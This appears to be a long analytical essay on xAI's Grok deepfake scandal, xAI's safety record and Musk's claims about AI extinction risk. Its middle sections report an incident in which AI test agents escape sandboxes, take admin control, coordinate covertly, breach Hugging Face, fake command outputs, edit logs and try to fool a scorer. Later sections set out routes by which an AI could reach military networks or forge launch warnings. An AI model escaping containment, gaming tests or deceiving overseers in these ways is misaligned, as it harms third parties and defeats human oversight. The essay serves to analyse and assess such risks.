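Early in January, X announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It did not describe the incident as a malfunction. The users were to blame, but Grok made the pictures, and xAI could have made it refuse. X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers and then added further measures under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither of the numerical limits in xAI's December framework would have caught the problem, because one concerned biology and chemistry and the other honesty.

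Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it called X's new restrictions on image editing a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's new functions, and sent the Commission a report on those risks, before adding the functions to the site (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Musk now wants rival companies to make similar checks on each other's models.

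The restrictions only partly worked. Reuters found that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people even when told they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that SpaceX, in its share sale documents, put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

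By 14 October Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content and had not yet issued provisional findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the investigation covers X but not the separate Grok service, because British law does not cover images that a chatbot makes there. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December, which led Vergnolle to ask whether Europe needed more rules or only needed to enforce its existing ones.

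### The safety team

By early 2026 half of xAI's founders had left. Musk said some had gone in a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work, but former employees told The Verge that many people had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he saw safety as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes the same interviews, so the repeated coverage relies on two anonymous people. The departures are better established and included the head of product safety.

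Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI and that safety departments were fake, had no power and existed to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either and made the safest cars and rockets. He has a point that a department without power is of little use. But American regulators can order Tesla to recall its cars and can ground SpaceX's rockets, while AI models had no comparable regulator. Without an outside check, a company that makes everyone responsible for safety is also grading its own homework, in Musk's phrase.

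Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who worked on Grok, made more specific accusations when he sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025 before a planned presentation on the subject to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). According to Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026), Kim had worried that Grok might stir up discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, and he worked on reassessing its biases after the Hitler posts.

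Kim now runs a think tank on AI safety (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). In October he testified to New York's city council about Grok's risks (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026). His claims are still allegations, and he has an interest in winning.

### An F in the safety index

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. xAI got an F in the institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* and came seventh of nine companies. In the previous edition, it got a D and came fourth.

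The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then give letter grades for the areas they know best, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from zero for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them within each area and then across the six areas. xAI scored 0.65, while Anthropic came first with 2.66.

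| Area | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | B+ |

The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also objected that crossing a threshold was not tied to any decision about release. xAI's June framework addresses this criticism on paper, but it was not counted because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

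The grade partly reflects how little xAI disclosed. The company did not return the survey this time, and the institute admits that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. Still, the result would be hard to dismiss as the work of Musk's enemies, because he gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and one of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, was his expert witness in the OpenAI trial.

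### Is Musk inconsistent?

Landymore treats Musk's position as absurd, but taking his defence seriously leads to a more damaging criticism. Someone who builds a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway needs to be at least as careful as they are, or he only adds another careless builder. The index reviewers graded xAI well below Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the American rivals Musk says he wants to keep in check.

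Musk's warnings are also hard to reconcile with what his company does. At the summit he told the public to believe staff at other companies who called their models dangerous, but Kim says xAI fired him for raising similar concerns about Grok. Musk's example of a catastrophe was AI taking over military systems, yet the Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". Under its framework, xAI will go ahead only if the risk of losing control is acceptable, but Musk says loss of control is inevitable. So either xAI must stop at some point, which he has never suggested, or he finds losing control acceptable.

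Musk may still be sincere in his warnings about AI. If xAI closed tomorrow, its rivals would carry on, and the danger might hardly fall. This is a decent excuse for building frontier models, but a much poorer one for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report or weakening a safety team. xAI could do better on both without waiting for anyone else, and for little money compared with what it spends on chips.

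The case for mutual testing rests on the claim that developers overlook faults in their own models, not on how Musk behaves, and xAI's history is good evidence for that claim. But anyone who adopts his unexplained 10% to 20% estimate of the risk is trusting his judgement, and his handling of Grok is a reason to trust it less.

### Would rivals trust xAI, and would xAI accept testing?

Mutual testing would require Anthropic or OpenAI to give xAI access to an unreleased model. They would want to know who at xAI was qualified to test it, which is hard to say after the departures. They would also worry that xAI might copy the model. xAI recognizes this risk, since its own framework includes measures to stop outsiders from distilling its models' reasoning.

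The evidence is mixed on whether xAI would let rivals test its own models. Musk included xAI among the companies that should take part, and it has since signed the White House accord. It has also let outsiders test its models' hacking skills and read Grok's prompts. But it did not answer the institute's survey, and it removed outside review from its framework.

The missing numbers would also cause a practical problem. Suppose a rival found that a new Grok model answered 1 in 10 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The limit in the December framework was 1 in 20, so xAI would have had to hold the model back or openly break its own rule. Under the June framework, xAI could call the result acceptable, and the rival could not point to a published limit that the model had exceeded.

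## Whether a cyberattack could lead to human extinction

At the summit, a host asked how AI that can hack could kill everyone, and Musk answered that it might take control of military systems and launch a weapon. For that to cause extinction, a model would need a reason to do it, a way into military networks, and a way to get weapons launched, and the resulting war would have to leave no survivors. The incident Musk told the audience to look up is strong evidence that AI agents can break into technology companies without being told to. There is much less evidence that they could get into military networks or get weapons launched, and most research on nuclear war suggests that some people would survive.

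### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and most were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other. They got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and is now on the market.

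The trouble started two months before the attack, during training. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on an internal store of software |
| 4–8 July | The store fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
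| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back online |
| 10 July | An agent shares Hugging Face login credentials that it found exposed on the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Agents gain full control of an OpenAI research cluster (a group of linked computers), and an OpenAI alarm goes off |
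| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

OpenAI had a chance to stop this much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and getting online, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and restarted the tests.

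Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models on its site or with its own software releases. Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

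Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

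According to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to AI tests, a database, and some of Hugging Face's source code repositories. The Decoder reports that they also reached credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI says its own customer data and products were unaffected.

In their written reasoning, the agents' most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI asked two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping them under control. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of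 the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it, but they then worried that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

They were wrong about the scorer. The version OpenAI used did not check how an agent found its answer, so the attack gained them no points.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. It now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In late August the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected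 machines, replaced credentials and arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes, any day of the week.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should be expected to do well on it and may do less well on a different one.

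### How accurate was Musk?

Musk said that agents had attacked Hugging Face for a week, but according to The Decoder, they carried out about 17,600 actions there over two and a half days. The whole episode lasted from May to July.

He was roughly right that OpenAI took a week to notice. OpenAI realised whose agents they were nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If anything, he understated the delay, because the first unauthorised internet access came 54 days before the alarm on 19 July.

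He was also right that the agents had gained administrator access at OpenAI, first to the software store and later to a research cluster. "OpenAI's servers" could suggest the machines that run ChatGPT, but there is no sign that the agents reached those. The public has only OpenAI's account of how far they got. The extent of the break-in was outside the scope of METR and Redwood's review, which covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. The agents took over the research cluster six days after that period ended.

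According to 李's summary above the transcript, Musk also said that the agents' reasoning showed them planning how to avoid being discovered by humans. The abridged dialogue does not include the remark. Greenblatt, however, says the agents put a lot of work into hiding their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious change to some software with a misleading description.

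So Musk overstated this, although the correction is less reassuring than it sounds. In more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command. The fakes were obvious tests, but a method that fools a scorer could also fool a person reading the same transcript. Agents also tried to edit the records of what they had done. METR and Redwood did not find that they had succeeded in editing the records that mattered, which is why the investigators could reconstruct so much.

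### Do all intelligent models try to escape?

The incident is good evidence for the weaker version of Musk's general rule, that intelligent models can escape their restrictions. Agents got past isolation that OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI expects many other models, including freely downloadable ones, to have similar abilities soon.

The stronger claim, that any sufficiently intelligent model will try, does not follow, because nearly all the evidence comes from one model. According to Greenblatt, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, but it is hard to tell how much better it behaved without knowing how many agents ran on each model.

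Agents running on the same model also behaved differently. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some of the rest refused outright, including one that saw what the others were doing and reasoned that it was "clearly unethical. We won't." Since these agents were about equally intelligent, something else must explain the difference. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. Intelligence alone can't be the cause of behaviour that changes so much with the setting. (A hundredth of the original rate could still mean many incidents if enough people run such agents on hard tasks.)

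As far as anyone can tell, the agents went online because it helped them pass a test, not because they sought freedom for its own sake. In one respect this is more worrying than a wish to escape, because almost any difficult goal is easier to reach with more access. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. AI theorists had long predicted something like this, calling it instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different aims will seek the same means. The evidence fits a narrower version of Musk's rule, in which a capable model with a hard enough task and weak enough safeguards may break its restrictions to finish the task.

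### A reason to kill

Musk's scenario requires all four steps to happen, so its probability is found by multiplying the chance of each step given the ones before it. If each of those chances were 1 in 10, the scenario would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If each were 50%, it would have about a 6% chance. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the calculations only show how much the result depends on the least likely steps.

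The RAND Corporation, a think tank, studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. It concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI could still do great damage if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

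Nothing in the July incident suggests that any agent wanted to hurt people. Launching a missile would not help an agent pass a hacking test, and some agents ruled out far less harmful actions. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another told it not to because that would mean manipulating a real person.

Still, an agent with no murderous aim of its own could be dangerous if it accepted one from somebody else. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. A person could exploit the same weakness, and some people have wanted mass death, including the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

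An AI that developed its own aim of eliminating humans would have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war. It would depend on power stations, data centres and chip factories, many of which are in or near the cities that missiles would hit. A nuclear war would probably destroy the AI too, unless it could already keep itself running without people. Otherwise, it would start one only if it were indifferent to its own future or badly mistaken. The idea that an AI would develop this aim on its own remains conjecture, but a person could give it one.

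### Getting into military networks

The host objected that military systems are not connected to the internet, and Musk replied that they must still get software updates. 凤凰网's *马斯克严厉警告* (2026) reports that he also said the updates could leave security holes, which he does not say explicitly in the transcript.

He is right on the general point. In 2008 malicious software on a USB stick got into the US military's classified networks, and the Pentagon took more than a year to remove it. The Stuxnet program, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian site that had no internet connection.

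The closest match to Musk's example is the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management program, and about 18,000 customers installed the updates. One customer was the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads. The US Department of Energy said the code had reached only business networks and had not affected the agency's national security work.

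To repeat this, an AI would have to tamper with a supplier's software before it was released. The July agents got partway there by accessing some of Hugging Face's source code. The company found that no altered software had shipped, but as Dubach points out, this does not mean the agents could not have altered any.

The systems that control nuclear launches are probably much harder to reach than Hugging Face, because they are old and specialised. Until 2019, one of the American systems for sending nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Replacing such equipment improves reliability, but the newer software has more suppliers and more updates, which could give attackers more ways in. The July agents were also easy to notice. They knocked out OpenAI's software store and got in each other's way, and Hugging Face caught them within days.

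However, an AI may not need to break in. Platformer reported that Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract. According to The Intercept, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Musk's xAI also sell language model services to the Pentagon. Nothing public suggests that these contracts give a model any role in launching nuclear weapons. But they weaken the host's objection, because a model on a classified network is already past the barrier he relied on.

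There is good evidence that intruders can reach isolated networks, and that AI models now run on some of these networks with the operators' permission. The idea that an AI could reach nuclear launch controls is conjecture. Outsiders can do little to test it because governments keep the design of those controls secret.

### Authority to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Crews receive the order in code and have to authenticate it, and no officer can launch a missile alone. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year.

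On 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said so together. The agreement is a political statement with no means of verification. It also leaves out Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal and inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to make retaliation possible even if the leadership was dead. By most accounts, Perimeter still needs people to launch anything, but little about it is certain.

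Policies like these stop governments from handing the decision to an AI, but an intruder has no reason to follow them. An intruder would still need several people to act, so an AI would do better to deceive those people than to send the order itself, the scenario Musk imagined.

False alarms show how that might work. In November 1979 a training scenario made a full-scale Soviet attack appear on screens at the American air defence command. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the warning was false. Both were accidents. If an AI forged matching warnings on several systems during a real crisis, they would be far harder to recognise as false. Keeping a human in the loop gives little protection when everything that person sees is false.

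Another possibility is that AI models give governments bad advice. A lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told The Intercept that current models were already pushing policymakers and militaries towards nuclear escalation. The best public support for this comes from simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old and no real lives were at stake, so the study is far from showing that a president would act on such advice from a chatbot.

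The false alarms that have already happened are the best evidence for this step. The idea that an AI could cause a false alarm that leads to a launch is conjecture, but I don't think it is far-fetched.

### Could nuclear war kill everyone?

According to Topçu, Musk spoke of an order to launch a single nuclear weapon. One warhead on a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million, which is a tiny fraction of humanity. Extinction would require that launch to set off a war between countries with large arsenals. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of them.

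Most deaths in such a war would probably come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter, and harvests would fail. In a *Nature Food* study, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the result. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia, about 360 million people die in the attacks and more than five billion starve within about two years.

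That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would not be extinction. If six billion of today's 8.3 billion people died, more than two billion would be left. The same study found that Australia could still feed its people in the worst case. Researchers also disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that the amount would be much lower than earlier studies had assumed.

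The models don't capture the collapse of trade, medicine and government very well, or possible violence among survivors over food. These could push the toll far above the estimates. But for humanity to die out, they would have to kill everybody, including people on remote islands in the southern hemisphere, and a few thousand survivors might be enough for a recovery. RAND also judged nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, includes nuclear weapons among the possible causes, so the idea is not fringe, but the evidence is against it.

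The host had asked how everyone would die. Most people could die in Musk's scenario, which is reason enough to guard against it, but it would take something more to kill the survivors.

### Pathogens and loss of control

RAND considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who wrote *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American, says in the article that he worries more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI doom, but he still takes the question seriously. Unlike a nuclear strike, an engineered pathogen would not need a president's order, and it could spread to places that no country would target with bombs. But somebody would have to make it in a laboratory, and isolated communities might escape it. An AI could not do this with hacking skill alone and would probably need human helpers or capable robots.

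The second route is a gradual loss of control. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI in charge could easily kill everyone and would have billions of years to do it. That would give it time to kill any survivors, who are the main obstacle to extinction in the nuclear scenario. But the argument assumes that humans lose control and never regain it, which is the hardest step. An AI with billions of years available also has no particular reason to act within the ten years the host asked about, so the argument supports a higher long-run risk of extinction but adds little to the case for extinction in that period.

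Loss of control may not involve an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people handing over work, then business decisions, then parts of government, because AI does each better or more cheaply. In this scenario, the economy and the state eventually no longer depend on people, and people can't make either serve them. Companies already delegate a growing share of their work to AI. The later stages are a forecast, and even if they happen, humans might survive with little power.

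Musk could have given this answer on stage, since he had told the *Economist* in July that humans would probably not be in control in ten years. The answer would also have met the host's objection about isolated networks, because an AI does not have to break into systems that people have already handed over to it.

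## The week before the summit and the source of the ten-year question

The ten-year period in the host's question most likely came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote on 8 September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that day and had given a shorter deadline. Four days later, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Musk endorsed it about an hour later.

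Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reproduces most of the posts with their times, which convert to US Eastern time as follows:

| September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th, 8:04 p.m. | Coxon announces his resignation on X |
| 8th, 9:27 p.m. | Hubinger replies with his estimate |
| 11th | The press reports that Sam Altman has told OpenAI's staff the company may slow down |
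| 12th, 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 12th, 11:01 a.m. | Musk reposts it with "Dario is right" |
| 12th, 12:30 p.m. | Altman agrees with Amodei |
| 12th, 6:59 p.m. | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports the essay |
| 14th (already the 15th in China) | Musk speaks to the All-In Summit |

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In a second post he said the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives toned this down for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

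Coxon's "end of the decade" means 2029 or 2030, roughly three or four years after he wrote. Topçu reports him as saying that colleagues believed AI could kill humanity within ten years, which moves the deadline to 2036. The mistake is easy to make because Hubinger's "next decade" was circulating at the same time.

Coxon gave no probability, and his claim was about what other people believe. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but two of his former colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed him in public. Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose output is too difficult or plentiful for people to check unaided. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Marks as saying that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more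 worried.

His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, because researchers who see the dangers keep working in the belief that a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He did not call the work fake, but he also objected to private companies making this decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. When he said "Neither company is acting responsibly", he was therefore criticising both for taking part in the race at all, not accusing Anthropic of a particular breach.

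More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune (2026), and by 17 September the first one had 172 million views. More senior people had made the same argument at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) noted in a separate article. On the day Coxon resigned, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also hoping for a slowdown. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI said its AI agents were already doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did.

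### Hubinger's estimate

Hubinger replied to Coxon 83 minutes after the resignation post. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his personal estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

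The estimate has a time span and a clear outcome, so it is more precise than any of Musk's, but it is only a lower bound. ">10%" covers both 11% and 40%, although someone who believed 40% would probably have said so.

Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He was worried about future systems that could improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control. So his 10% figure combines the chance that somebody builds such a system by 2036 with the chance that it then kills everyone. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody builds one, his figure implies a 12.5% chance that it kills everyone. If he thinks there is a 50% chance, the implied risk from the system rises to 20%. Two people could agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and still give different ten-year figures because they disagree about when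 it will arrive.

A host at the summit turned this into a yes-or-no question about whether we will all be dead in ten years. Hubinger's figure, read naturally, implies that we probably won't be, but that the chance is more than one in ten. Musk could have given that answer in a sentence, whether or not he agreed with it.

Other prominent researchers soon said similar things. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reported. Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon's posts. He wrote that if developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a year earlier Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going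 "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

Four similar numbers from these people are weaker evidence than four from people who had formed their views independently. Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016, and people in this small field read each other's work.

### What surveys have found

Most AI researchers and forecasters have given much lower figures than Hubinger's, though the main surveys are now several years old. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer to one question was a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the next 100 years.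 The mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high numbers.

Other respondents got the same question without a time limit, and their median was also 5%. Another randomly chosen group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the answer should have been no higher, but the median was 10%. Respondents whose median is higher for a narrower question are not reporting carefully worked-out beliefs.

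The Forecasting Research Institute prepared its questions more carefully. In 2022 it ran a months-long tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and 80 experts on various risks. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%.

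People who work on AI safety give far higher answers. At one AI safety summit, about 60 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, and nine attendees said 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates cover all causes.

| Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Median | Per decade, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
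| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | 100 years | 5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI | Until 2100 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI | Until 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Safety summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Until 2100 | 25% | About 4% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction by AI | Ten years | Over 10% (his own estimate) | Over 10% |

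The last column puts the answers on one scale by spreading the risk evenly over time, though few of these people would do so. Different time frames can't explain the gap between Hubinger's answer and that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. Even if all of their 5% risk fell in the first ten years, it would be half his minimum of 10%, and their question covered disempowerment as well as death. The median answer at the safety summit is compatible with his.

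A better reason to discount the surveys is that they are old. Their respondents had not seen AI agents break into companies or models do much of a laboratory's research. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the tournament's superforecasters had expected that in 2035 and the experts in 2030. People who underestimated the speed of progress by that much would presumably raise their estimates of near-term risk if asked again. It is hard to guess by how much, because faster progress does not by itself show that AI will want to kill anyone.

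### Why the answers differ so much

More discussion does not seem to narrow the disagreement. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks considering each other's arguments. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%.

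Much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Sceptics tend to start from history, in which humanity has survived every new technology and every forecast of its end has failed, so they think a claim of extinction within a lifetime needs extraordinary evidence. Worried people tend to start from the claim that humans have never faced anything more intelligent than themselves, which would make past survival weak evidence. The next few years may not settle this, since both sides think a decade without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome.

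In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers and societies act. That is a good reason to ask forecasters what they assume. One person may estimate 10% on the assumption that companies carry on as they are, while another gives the same figure but allows for a slowdown that the warnings help to bring about.

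People inside an AI company can also mean something different by a number than what the public hears. Axios suggests that a 10% estimate there can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. It compares the effect on outsiders to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Even as shorthand, 10% is alarming when it comes from the person in charge of the work, because great uncertainty about whether a product will kill everyone is itself a reason for caution.

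Several selection effects make the staff of AI companies a poor sample of informed opinion, and they pull in different directions:

- Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company more concerned with safety, so it attracts people who already thought AI was powerful and dangerous.
- People who think the danger is too great to justify the work don't apply, or leave as Coxon did. People who think there is no danger seldom apply for safety jobs.
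- Employees usually own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to believe that the work is worth continuing.
- A post announcing that everyone may die reaches 100 million people. A colleague's post giving the chance as 0.5% would not.

Marks's remark that senior staff worry more also has two possible explanations. They may know more about unreleased models, or they may have joined early, when few people wanted such jobs unless they were already worried. Insiders have also been wrong before. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Staff at these companies know best what their models can do today, but their estimates of extinction risk depend on systems that they, like outsiders, have not seen.

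### Amodei's essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei thought this acceleration, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second is the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he argued that a swarm of agents with the same aims and greater abilities could be catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This danger is nearer, more specific and far smaller than the one the summit host asked about. He gave no probability of extinction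 in the opening statement of his case.

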